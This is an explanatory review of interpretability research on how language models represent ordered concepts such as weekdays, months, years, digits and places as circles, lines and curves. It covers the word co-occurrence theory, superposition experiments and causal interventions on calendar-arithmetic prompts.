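As in GPT-2, a circle doesn't guarantee correct answers. Qwen2.5 3B had one of the clearest circles but chose the right person in only 36% of the date questions, close to the one in three expected from guessing. In Llama 3.2 3B, which did much better, adding noise to a two-dimensional subspace found by SMDS lowered accuracy, while adding noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. So the model uses information in that plane, but adding noise cannot show whether it uses the circular arrangement.

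### Lines for sizes and digits

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) starts from the psychological finding that people and many animals who learn only that A comes before B, and B before C, can infer that A comes before C. They judge distant pairs more easily than neighbouring ones, as if comparing positions on a line.

Singh trained one-layer transformers only on neighbouring pairs from a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items, and tested them on distant pairs. When a model trained on 15 items did best on these tests, the first principal component of its embeddings had a correlation of 0.96 with the hidden order. The models were more confident about distant pairs than about closer ones.

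Singh's explanation assumes that the model reads an item's rank along a single direction w. Training requires each item to score at least a margin γ above the one before, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours short embeddings. Any part of an embedding perpendicular to w adds length without improving the score, so the shortest solution is a straight line with equal gaps of γ. No such line exists for a relation that wraps around, such as the order of the weekdays.

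Singh then looked for lines in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model already trained on ordinary text, by giving it isolated words for the ten digits, the twelve months and a range of sizes from "tiny" to "gigantic". The best correlation between rank and a principal component was about 0.81 for the digits, lower for the sizes and 0.41 for the months. The digits lined up on the second component because 0 lay far from the other digits on the first. Feucht and colleagues cite evidence that models also represent numbers with features that repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so a line is only part of the representation.

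Singh interprets the low correlation for months as a sign that they form a cycle, but does not test for a loop. Projecting a perfect circle of twelve months onto one direction can give any correlation from 0 to 0.79, depending on the direction. Twelve points in random order would also give a correlation of at least 0.41, positive or negative, almost one time in five. The result is compatible with a circle, a noisy line or no order at all, so evidence for a month circle has to come from other studies.

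The directions for digits, months and sizes were nearly perpendicular to one another. The model seems to order each concept along its own axis, with no general direction for "earlier" or "smaller".

### Places, colours and the rest of the catalogue

Places were among the first ordered concepts studied in language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that linear probes can recover the coordinates of places and the dates of historical events from a model's activations.

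Modell applied his more flexible probe to places from their data and found that three functions of location were much easier to predict than the others at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. This suggests that the places lie on a bent sheet rather than a flat map. In all three models they tested, Tiblias and colleagues found that a sphere fitted cities around the world better than a plane, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sphere scored 2.29 and the plane 1.93.

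Earlier researchers also described language-model activations for stars and other celestial objects as a sphere. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) reanalysed these activations in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. In five of seven models, they found more than the three dimensions of an ordinary sphere, including further groups of components that vary in finer waves across the sky. They also found interleaved circles of major and minor chords in ChordBERT, a model trained on chord sequences instead of text.

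In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, where hue forms a loop around the bowl and lightness is the other dimension.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that months form a closed loop and years form an open curve with ripples, both in language models and in simpler word embeddings. They trace both shapes to how often the words occur together in text.

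| Concept | Shape | Model and layer | Sources | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | Loop | GPT-2, layer 7; Mistral 7B, layer 8 | Engels and colleagues | Strong for the order, weaker for an exact circle |
| Days of the year | Loop | Seven models with 2 to 8 billion parameters | Tiblias and colleagues | Good; the semicircle is a close rival |
| Clock times | Loop | Several models, depending on the token | David and Fomin; Tiblias and colleagues | Mixed |
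| Colours | Loop by hue | OpenAI text embeddings; Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Modell and colleagues; Bhalla and colleagues | Moderate, mostly from plots |
| Years | Open curve | GPT-2, layer 7; Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | Modell and colleagues; Modell | Strong |
| Sizes and digits | Roughly a line | Qwen2.5 1.5B, several layers | Singh | Limited to one model and a few words |
| Durations | Logarithmic line | Seven models with 2 to 8 billion parameters | Tiblias and colleagues | Uncertain, as the test labels were themselves logarithmically spaced |
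| Places | Map or sphere | Llama 2 7B, layer 16; three smaller models | Modell; Tiblias and colleagues | Strong for a map, moderate for a sphere |

### What seven or twelve points can show

A plot of the weekdays has only seven points, and the researcher usually chooses which components and layer to show. If seven points lie around a centre in random order, the chance that they follow calendar order in either direction is 1 in 360. That is small for a single plot chosen in advance, but pairs of the first five components at each of 32 layers give 320 plots, and a search through all of them would find about 0.9 correct orders by chance on average. For twelve months the chance is 1 in about 20 million, so searching 320 plots makes no practical difference.

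Months can appear in the correct order without forming a closed loop. They could lie along a horseshoe, which differs from a ring only in the gap between December and January. Some projections also make an open curve look closed. Karkada and colleagues showed that, for an open sequence such as the years, each principal component is approximately a wave along the sequence. In the simplest case, the first three components complete half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles. A plot of the second and third components then shows the middle two thirds of the sequence as a closed loop. The two ends of the sequence cross where the loop closes and extend beyond it.

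A two-dimensional plot can also miss bending. When Modell and colleagues added a third component to the weekday and month circles from Mistral, both were clearly distorted. Storan and colleagues describe a closed but bent loop for months in word embeddings. The months go around a circle once a year while a third coordinate rises and falls twice, like the rim of a Pringle crisp.

Supervised methods such as probes and SMDS carry a different risk, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a linear map can generally send the seven weekday centroids to any seven points in a plane, including points on a perfect circle. Testing on new sentences about the same days doesn't fully solve this. A probe could learn a separate position for each day and still place new sentences about Monday at Monday's position, even on a circle that puts Thursday next to Monday. A better control is to refit the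 probe with the days in a scrambled order, or to leave out every sentence about one day and check whether the probe puts that day in the right gap.

Comparing all the distances in the full activation space avoids having to choose a projection. David and Fomin do this by computing a correlation across pairs of days, with a significance test, and they combine it with a measure of whether the sequence closes. Seven days can form only 360 different rings, so if the test compares the calendar order with every other order, its p-value can't be below about 0.003.

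David and Fomin also use persistent homology, which links points within a set distance of each other and records when holes appear and fill in as that distance grows. A hole that lasts over a wide range of distances suggests a loop. But with 7 to 12 points there is little to record, and David and Fomin use the method only to confirm their other measures.

Storan and colleagues compared the month embeddings with positions predicted from word statistics, and shuffled the month labels as a control. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 with the true labels and 0.35 with shuffled ones. The shuffled score is well above zero because they rotated the points into the best alignment before comparing them, which produces some agreement even when the labels are wrong.

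The most direct remedy is to use more points. Days of the year provide up to 365 values, so researchers can see how the curve runs from one month to the next. Only times of day fall between two weekdays, and researchers disagree about whether models place those times along the circle.

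## Why does training on text produce circles?

Language models learn circular representations while being trained to predict the next token. Karkada and colleagues trace the loop of months and the open curve of years to a regularity in ordinary text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that this regularity produces the shapes in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. They support the same explanation for language models with experiments, but have not proved it.

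### From word counts to positions in space

Karkada and colleagues count two words as co-occurring if they are at most 16 words apart, and they give closer pairs more weight. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a co-occurring pair consists of words i and j, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. If two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would be about PᵢPⱼ. The association between the words measures the departure from this:

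Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The association between two words is zero when they co-occur at the rate expected by chance, and it lies between −2 and 2. Words that co-occur three times as often as expected by chance have an association of 1.

Word2vec, a popular method for training word embeddings, brings the vectors of words that often co-occur closer together and pushes those of unrelated words apart. An earlier result, on which the theory rests, is that this comes close to minimising

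Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

over all pairs of words. Here wᵢ is the vector for word i, and wᵢ · wⱼ is the inner product of two vectors, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results.

A vocabulary has tens of thousands of words and an embedding usually has far fewer dimensions, so the vectors can't match every entry of M. The best approximation keeps the strongest patterns in the matrix, which are its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector gives each word a value such that multiplying by the matrix only rescales the whole set of values, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the eigenvectors, scaled to length one and in descending order of eigenvalue, then

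wᵢ = (√λ₁ · v₁(i), √λ₂ · v₂(i), …)

Each extra dimension adds a finer pattern. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same result to hierarchies of concepts, where the association between two words weakens as their distance on a tree increases. For months, the task is to find the eigenvectors of a matrix of associations that depend on the interval between two dates.

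### A small case with four seasons

Suppose that each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix of this kind is called circulant. Its eigenvectors are always waves that complete a whole number of cycles, whatever the entries are. The entries affect only the eigenvalues. If C(d) is the association between words d steps apart among n words, the wave with k cycles has the eigenvalue

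λₖ = Σ C(d) · cos(2πkd/n), summed over d = 0, 1, …, n − 1

The four seasons have four such patterns.

| Pattern | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One cycle, cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| One cycle, sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Two cycles | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

To get the embeddings, we scale each pattern to length one and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, 0.71. The two one-cycle patterns put spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71), which are four evenly spaced points on a circle. The two-cycle pattern contributes nothing because its eigenvalue is zero.

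These three coordinates reproduce the original table. For spring and summer, the constant part contributes 0.5 to the inner product and the circle contributes 0, so the total is 0.5. For spring and autumn, the circle contributes −0.5, which brings the total to 0. Principal component analysis subtracts the average of the four points, which removes the constant part and leaves the circle.

The points lie on a circle rather than an ellipse because the sine and cosine patterns have the same eigenvalue. Shifting every season forward by one turns the cosine pattern into the sine pattern and leaves the matrix unchanged, so their eigenvalues must be equal. This is why Karkada and colleagues call the regularity a symmetry.

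The symmetry guarantees waves, but it does not guarantee that the slowest wave will be the strongest. If opposite seasons had an association of 0.5 and neighbouring seasons had an association of 0, the two-cycle pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.5 and the circle would have an eigenvalue of 0.5. The circle comes first in the original table because association fades with distance.

### Twelve months and the higher waves

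For twelve months, there are five pairs of waves, one pair for each frequency from one to five cycles a year, and a single wave that alternates from month to month. Each pair places the months on its own circle. A step of one month is a turn of 30 degrees on the first circle and 60 degrees on the second, so January and July land on the same point on the second circle.

To predict the sizes of these circles, one needs to know how association depends on the interval. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay fits the months well. They measure the year on a scale from −1 to 1, so that a full cycle has length 2, and write

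C(Δx) = Σ exp(−|Δx + 2n| / σ), summed over all whole numbers n

where Δx is the interval between two months and σ sets how slowly the association fades. The sum over n is there because a text that mentions April and January may mean the January before, the January after, or one in a more distant year. If the points are closely spaced, the circle with n cycles a year has a radius proportional to

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²) ), where kₙ = πn

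With σ = 1, for example, a₁ is 0.43, a₂ is 0.22 and a₃ is 0.15. The slowest wave is always the largest, so a plot of the first two principal components shows the months in calendar order. But under the formula, a₂ stays above half of a₁ however slowly the association fades, so the months can't lie on a flat circle. The wave with two cycles a year bends their loop into the Pringle shape.

Storan and colleagues repeated the analysis on text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The eigenvalues they report imply that the second circle's radius was about two thirds of the first's. The first circle was slightly oval, about 17% longer in one direction than the other, because real month statistics are only approximately symmetric. Moving from one month to the next typically meant a turn of 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 degrees on the second.

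### Sequences that do not wrap around

Suppose the four items are successive decades instead of seasons, so that they form an open sequence. Neighbours still have an association of 0.5, but the first and fourth now have an association of 0, so the matrix is no longer circulant. After subtracting the average, its eigenvalues are 1.31, 0.75 and 0.19. No two are equal, so no pair of components places the decades on a circle.

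The first two components put the decades at (0.69, 0.43), (0.43, −0.43), (−0.43, −0.43) and (−0.69, 0.43), which form a horseshoe. The first coordinate falls with each decade, while the second goes down and comes back up.

Karkada and colleagues prove the general case for the exponential decay without wrap-around. The formula for aₙ still gives the size of each wave, but the waves no longer have to complete whole cycles. For odd n, the frequency is the solution of

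kₙ = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σkₙ)

and a similar equation holds for even n. The later, faster waves have smaller amplitudes and are the ripples that researchers have found in the curves for years and numbers.

Such a curve can bend through many dimensions and still allow a linear probe to recover the position x along it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line:

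x = (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first wave in this series accounts for 61% of the variance in x, the first two for 76% and the first ten for 94%. Karkada and colleagues prove that when a probe can use k principal components, the remaining error falls at least as fast as 1/k, or 1/√k for a two-dimensional map.

Their proof covers sequences that wrap around. These are harder because the coordinate has to jump from its highest value to its lowest where the cycle restarts. An open sequence has no jump, and with σ = 1 its first component alone accounts for about 95% of the variance in x. This explains how Gurnee and Tegmark could read dates with a linear probe even though the years lie on a curve. The earlier point that no single direction puts the weekdays in order holds only within the plane of a circle, since a direction that also uses the higher waves can order them.

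To test the prediction, Karkada and colleagues trained probes on the embeddings of 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the remaining years, repeating this for 100 random splits. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as the probe used more components. At around 60 components, the number of training years, the probe could fit them exactly, and its errors on the other years rose sharply. Penalizing large weights removed this spike.

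### Tests in Wikipedia and in language models

Researchers have tested the theory's premise about text separately from its conclusion about geometry. Karkada and colleagues tested the premise on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The associations between months were close to circulant, and the exponential decay fitted them well except for the association of a month with itself. That mismatch adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it doesn't change the order of the waves. In text8, Storan and colleagues replaced the association of each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variance.

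The premise that closer concepts are more strongly associated in text can also be false. Storan and colleagues found almost no relation in text8 between the association of two celestial objects and their closeness in the sky (a correlation of 0.01), presumably because most of the words have other uses. In four observing guides, with less than a hundredth as much text, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. They chose these four from 24 astronomy books because the four passed a test for this relation, so the guides show only that some texts have the required statistics.

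Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted curves with word embeddings from Wikipedia. The months formed a loop in the right order. When the researchers treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates traced the predicted curves in much finer detail. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve with ripples. This curve had kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they break the symmetry.

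This agreement is partly built in, because both groups computed their embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of running word2vec. Their comparisons therefore test whether the statistics of months and years are regular enough for the formulas to apply. They rely on the earlier result to show that training finds the eigenvectors.

Because their activations are not computed from M, the language models are a more independent test. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the activation at the last token. The months again formed a loop, and the years formed an open, rippled curve. The principal components for 48 US states varied gradually across the map, and did the same in EmbeddingGemma, a text embedding model.

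The activations also contained structure that the theory doesn't cover. Gemma 2 2B reads a year digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 had similar activations because they end in the same digits. For the states, the strongest component separated two-token names such as New York from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. They judged the match mainly by looking at plots. The formulas fit the relative sizes of the waves and their frequencies better than the overall size of the curves. They usually get the overall size wrong because the simplest version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.

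None of these tests used weekdays, although Karkada and colleagues cite the weekday circle as a motivation. If the association between two weekdays depended only on the interval between them, the theory would predict three circles, with one, two and three cycles a week. Only the first would show the days in calendar order. The order around the second would be Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

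The premise is less obvious for weekdays than for months. Saturday and Sunday are both part of the weekend and share many activities, so they may co-occur more than Tuesday and Wednesday do. A moderate difference would distort the circle without destroying it. This might contribute to the uneven gaps that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B, but none of these studies has tested this.

### A circle without the months' own co-occurrences

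The month circle depends on more than how often months occur near other months. Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and left the rest of the 25,000-word matrix unchanged. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the edited matrix. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors closely matched the deleted associations.

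The explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that word i is most common at time tᵢ of the year, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If the words are otherwise independent, the association between any two of them depends only on tᵢ − tⱼ. The symmetry then holds for the whole seasonal vocabulary, in which the months are only 12 words among many.

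The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects the same 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly changes the leading eigenvectors, and the circle remains because the month vectors get their order from words like "ski" and "beach".

To check this, the researchers built a small matrix from the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with no association between months. The months still appeared in the right order. When the researchers used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months were no longer in order. As they added seasonal words, the error in the reconstructed circle fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of words. The error fell more slowly with random words.

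Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words by how well their vectors lined up with particular months on the circle. The small test therefore shows that a few such words are enough, but it is weak evidence that seasonality is what these words have in common. The deletion in the full matrix involved no selection, so it doesn't have this problem. However, deleting sentences from a corpus, unlike deleting entries from a matrix, would also remove some of the links between months and seasonal words. The experiment was on word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model on altered text.

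### Circles from compression

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point, superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. In the usual account of superposition, nearly perpendicular directions keep interference small. Elhage and colleagues developed this account mainly for features that occur independently. They saw that correlated features distort the regular arrangements and sometimes merge, but said they were far from a comprehensive theory of such cases.

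Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on text. Its input f is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia. The network compresses this list into m numbers and then tries to recover it. For word i, the reconstruction is

ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where wᵢ is the direction for word i, bᵢ is a constant, and the sum over all other words j is the interference. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, the network does better if their directions have a positive inner product. The presence of "December" then raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is usually right. If "Christmas" is in fact absent, a negative bᵢ can push the total below zero, and the ReLU turns it into zero.

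The trained network reconstructed "Christmas" on its own as only 0.2, where the correct value is 1. In 81% of the validation passages that contained the word, the other words improved the estimate. The months formed a circle, and seasonal words pointed towards the months they occur with. If all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel out.

Whether a circle appears depends on how much the network has to compress its features. Prieto and colleagues showed this by training an autoencoder on twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, so there was no circle.

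The same tendency appeared in real text. The month circle was clear in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, but in larger ones the months became perpendicular. The first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their ordered arrangement up to larger sizes. Weight decay also favours shared directions, because it penalises squared length. Giving 10,000 words separate directions of length one produces a total squared length of 10,000, while projecting them all onto a shared 1,000-dimensional space produces only 1,000.

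This study covers weekdays only in its appendices. An autoencoder trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, arranged the seven days in order around a circle, and so did principal component analysis of the word data itself. This is direct evidence that word statistics alone can produce the weekday circle, but it consists of a few plots. The study doesn't measure how closely the association between two weekdays follows the number of days between them.

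Prieto and colleagues also found the month circle in a two-layer transformer trained to report which words had appeared so far in a text. This model is closer to a language model, but its task rewards remembering which words occur together, so a circle is less surprising in it than in a model trained to predict the next token.

### How the two accounts differ

In both accounts, the months form a circle because of the leading patterns in word statistics, which seasonal words share. The accounts differ on what would happen in a model with unlimited dimensions. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the inner products between word vectors have to match the associations between words, so extra dimensions make the match more exact and the circle stays. In the account of Prieto and colleagues, the network has to recover which words were present, and the circle saves space, so a larger network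 can do without it.

In the simplest version of Karkada and colleagues' theory, the months still form a circle after their associations with each other are deleted, but only because the embedding has fewer dimensions than there are words. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors would match the deleted entries too, and the month vectors would be perpendicular to one another.

It is not yet known whether compression alone explains the circles in language models. On Prieto and colleagues' account, the months should be among the first concepts to lose their circle as models grow, because they are common words. But Engels and colleagues still found the circle in Mistral 7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. Either 4,096 dimensions are still too few to represent everything the model needs without compression, or something else also maintains the circle. Comparing the geometry of the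 months across models of increasing width, trained on the same text, would help to decide between these explanations.

Prieto and colleagues argue that the circle need not count against the linear representation hypothesis. In their account, each month can be a one-dimensional feature, and the twelve directions form a ring because the months are correlated. Engels and colleagues instead treat the ring as a single two-dimensional feature. The points have the same positions in both descriptions, so their positions can't show which is correct.

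Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish features that record whether something is present from features that encode a value, such as an angle. They trained a small network to add numbers from 0 to 112 with wrap-around. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data, so there were no correlations for the network to learn. The numbers still formed circles, because the network needed them to do the addition. It was right 94% of the time when the researchers kept only the directions for the relevant sines and cosines, but 3% of the time when they removed those directions.

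A circle in a language model could come from word statistics, from its usefulness for calendar arithmetic, or from both. These origins are hard to tell apart for weekdays, because the days that occur together most often in text are probably also neighbours in calendar arithmetic. Even if word statistics can produce the circle, the model may also compute with it.

### Context and the word "May"

Karkada and colleagues suggest that representational geometry largely follows from the statistics of text, whatever the task or architecture. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of number representations, gives a reason for caution. All the models it examined had waves of the kind the theory predicts in their number representations, but the values were linearly separable only with certain combinations of data, architecture, tokenization and optimiser. Two models can therefore have similar-looking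 waves but differ in what a linear readout can recover from them. In models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determined whether the waves emerged at all.

A more basic limit of the proofs is that a word embedding gives "May" one position for all its uses. In text8, "may" occurs 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months, mostly as a verb. Storan and colleagues kept only the occurrences next to a number or another month, which left 3,129. Without this filter, their average cosine similarity for the months was 0.90 instead of 0.96. Karkada and colleagues did not filter the word in their Wikipedia embeddings but left it out when they computed the principal components.

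A language model can use the rest of a sentence to interpret a word. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B each month as a single word, the activation for "May" stayed away from the circle through all the layers. When they used the prompt "The month of the year is May", the activation started away from the circle but moved towards it from layer to layer. The activation for "May" therefore combines what the model learned about the word in training with what the prompt implies about its meaning. A theory based on how often pairs of words co-occur cannot describe the effect of the prompt, which Karkada and colleagues leave as an open problem. This effect matters even more when a prompt changes the order of the days or months, and not just the meaning of a single word.

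## Does replacing a weekday's position on the circle change the model's answer?

Replacing a weekday's position on the circle changes the answer in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Engels and colleagues gave both models calendar questions and, at the token for the named day or month, replaced its position on the circle with that of another day or month. The models then favoured the answer that would be correct for the replacement.

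### The calendar questions

The weekday prompts have the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and the month prompts have the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Pairing each of the seven days with intervals of one to seven days gives 49 weekday prompts, and pairing each of the twelve months with intervals of one to twelve months gives 144 month prompts. A model's logits are the scores it gives every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Engels and colleagues took the day or month with the highest logit as the answer and ignored all other tokens.

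| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

Although GPT-2 has circular representations, it does no better than guessing on either task. The two larger models do better, but both fail when the same kind of sum is written as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡".

Mistral's answer was one day too early in 13 of its 18 weekday errors and one month too early in 17 of its 19 month errors. This suggests that it usually had the right starting point but added the interval incorrectly. It got all 14 weekday questions with intervals of one or two days right and all seven with an interval of seven days wrong. Llama 3 8B made a different kind of mistake, answering Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 weekday errors.

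Llama 3 8B's weak weekday score may be particular to that version. It got 59% of the weekday questions right here, while the newer Llama 3.1 8B got 86% right on almost identical questions in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026).

### Writing a new day into the circle

To find the circle's plane at a given layer, Engels and colleagues took the activations at the day's token and kept only their top five principal components. They then fitted the circular probe P by minimising

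Σ ‖P·W·x − circle(α)‖²

over the prompts. Here x is the activation for one prompt, W extracts the five components, and α is the number of the day, this time counting from Monday = 0. The target is the day's position on a circle of radius 1:

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

For months, 12 replaces 7. Keeping only five components limits overfitting, because the probe then has five weights per coordinate, too few to map the seven days to arbitrary positions.

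The intervention replaces the whole activation at the day's token with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺( circle(α′) − P·W·x̄ )

where x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts and α′ is the new day. The matrix P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns a position in the plane back into five components, and Wᵀ turns those into a full activation. Engels and colleagues print the last term as x̄ alone, but x̄ has thousands of coordinates and circle(α′) has two, so they must mean the average's position in the plane. Applying the probe to x* then gives exactly circle(α′).

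On the circle, Monday is day 0, at (1, 0), and Thursday is day 3, at (−0.90, 0.43). We run the model on the prompt "Two days from Monday is" up to the chosen layer. We then replace the activation at the token "Monday" with the average activation, shifted to Thursday's position on the circle, and run the remaining layers. If those layers use the position on the circle to determine the day, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday, which is day 3 + 2 = 5.

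Ordinary patching would copy activations from a run on "Two days from Thursday is". This intervention takes nothing from such a run, and the only information it uses that is specific to Thursday is a pair of coordinates.

Engels and colleagues moved each of the 49 weekday prompts to each of the six other days, which makes 294 interventions, and did the same for months with 1,584. They measured the result by the average of

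logit of the original correct answer − logit of the new correct answer

In the example, this is the logit of Wednesday minus the logit of Saturday. A negative value means the new answer now has the higher logit.

The measure takes both answers from the calendar, even when the model would answer differently. Mistral answers the ordinary prompt "Two days from Thursday is" with Saturday, but Llama 3 8B answers it with Tuesday. Even a perfect switch from Monday to Thursday would therefore not make Llama answer Saturday. We need to know how large an effect any change at that token could have.

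### The effect from layer to layer

Engels and colleagues estimated this ceiling by patching in the entire activation at the day's token from a run on the other day. In the early layers, for both models and both tasks, changing only the position on the circle had almost the same effect as patching the entire activation. They considered the evidence strongest for weekdays.

Another baseline used the average activation without placing any day on the circle. If no information about the original day has reached other tokens by then, this baseline must score zero. Each pair of days occurs in both directions for every interval, so a general preference, such as one for Tuesday, would cancel out. A clearly negative score must therefore come from the position on the circle.

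The effect drops off around layers 15 to 17 of 32. By then, attention has copied the day to the last token, so a change at the day's token comes too late. Engels and colleagues located this step by patching the outputs of attention and MLP blocks in 40 pairs of prompts. Half of the pairs differed only in the starting point and half only in the interval. The most important components were MLPs at the day and interval tokens, attention that copies information to the last token, and further MLPs at the last token.

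Haim and McNamee found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen 2.5 7B. Changing the named day or month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. In the last third, changing the last token towards a different answer worked better.

Engels and colleagues summarized their result on their conference poster as "the circle is causal". The interventions show that a day's position on the circle in the early layers is enough for later layers to identify the day, but not how those layers add the interval. A model could work out that two days after Thursday is Saturday by rotating Thursday's position two sevenths of a circle, or by treating the seven positions as arbitrary labels and looking up the answer for each combination of day and interval.

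Engels and colleagues did not find a small set of MLP neurons that performs such a rotation. Feucht and colleagues refitted the circular probes on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the circle at the named day's token across the layers, but not at the last token in layer 18, where the model combines the day with the interval.

### Other positions and another plane

Engels and colleagues also tried positions that no weekday occupies. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tested 100 angles, at distances from the centre between 0 and 2. The weekdays themselves lie at distance 1. For several intervals, including two and three days, they mapped the model's top answer at each position. They concluded from the maps that the angle encodes the day. If later layers read the day along a single direction, the maps would show parallel stripes. Because the researchers recorded only the top answer, the maps do not show whether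 positions between two days have a meaning of their own.

One weakness of the five-component probe is that the researchers fitted it to the same prompts they tested it on. They therefore repeated the intervention at layer 8 of Mistral, using the plane that their sparse autoencoder search had found in ordinary text. They still had to fit a probe within this plane, but a linear probe with two inputs can only rotate, stretch, skew or flip the points. It cannot change their order around the centre, so the calendar order must already have been in the plane.

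The table shows the average logit difference after the intervention. The researchers fitted both probes at layer 8. The right-hand column shows the results of using them at layer 6 without refitting.

| Probe | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Five principal components of the task prompts | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| Plane from the sparse autoencoder | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.58 makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original, and −2.01 makes it about 7.5 times as probable, so the autoencoder's plane works slightly less well than the five-component probe at layer 8. At layer 6, the plane still works, while the probe has no average effect. This may be because the probe relies partly on details of layer 8 that are absent from layer 6, whereas the plane is closer to a feature that persists across layers. The comparison covers only one task in one model, but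 it links the circle in ordinary text to the answers on calendar questions.

### What averaging out the rest does to the inference

The intervention changes much more than the day's position on the circle, because it also sets everything outside the circle's plane to its average. Engels and colleagues did this because changing the position alone had a weaker effect. The rest of the activation also contains information about the day, so if we only change the position from Monday to Thursday, later layers receive information about both days.

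In another baseline with the same problem, they patched all five principal components from a run on the other day and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This usually worked less well than changing the circle and averaging out the rest, even though the circle's plane lies within those five components. The advantage of averaging out the rest must come largely from removing the other traces of Monday. Some of these traces could lie on the faster circles, with two and three cycles a week, that Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts, but the experiment did not separate them.

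The result therefore shows that the circle is sufficient when nothing else identifies the day, but not that it is necessary or how much it contributes in an ordinary run. Testing necessity would mean removing the circle, keeping everything else and seeing whether the model could still answer. Tiblias and colleagues came closer to such a test by adding noise to a plane in Llama 3.2 3B, but they used questions about dates that required no addition.

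In "Two days from Monday is", the interval comes first, so the activation at "Monday" can also contain information about "Two". The intervention erases that information by averaging, yet in the early layers it works almost as well as patching the whole activation. Later layers must therefore be able to get the interval from somewhere else, most likely from the token "Two".

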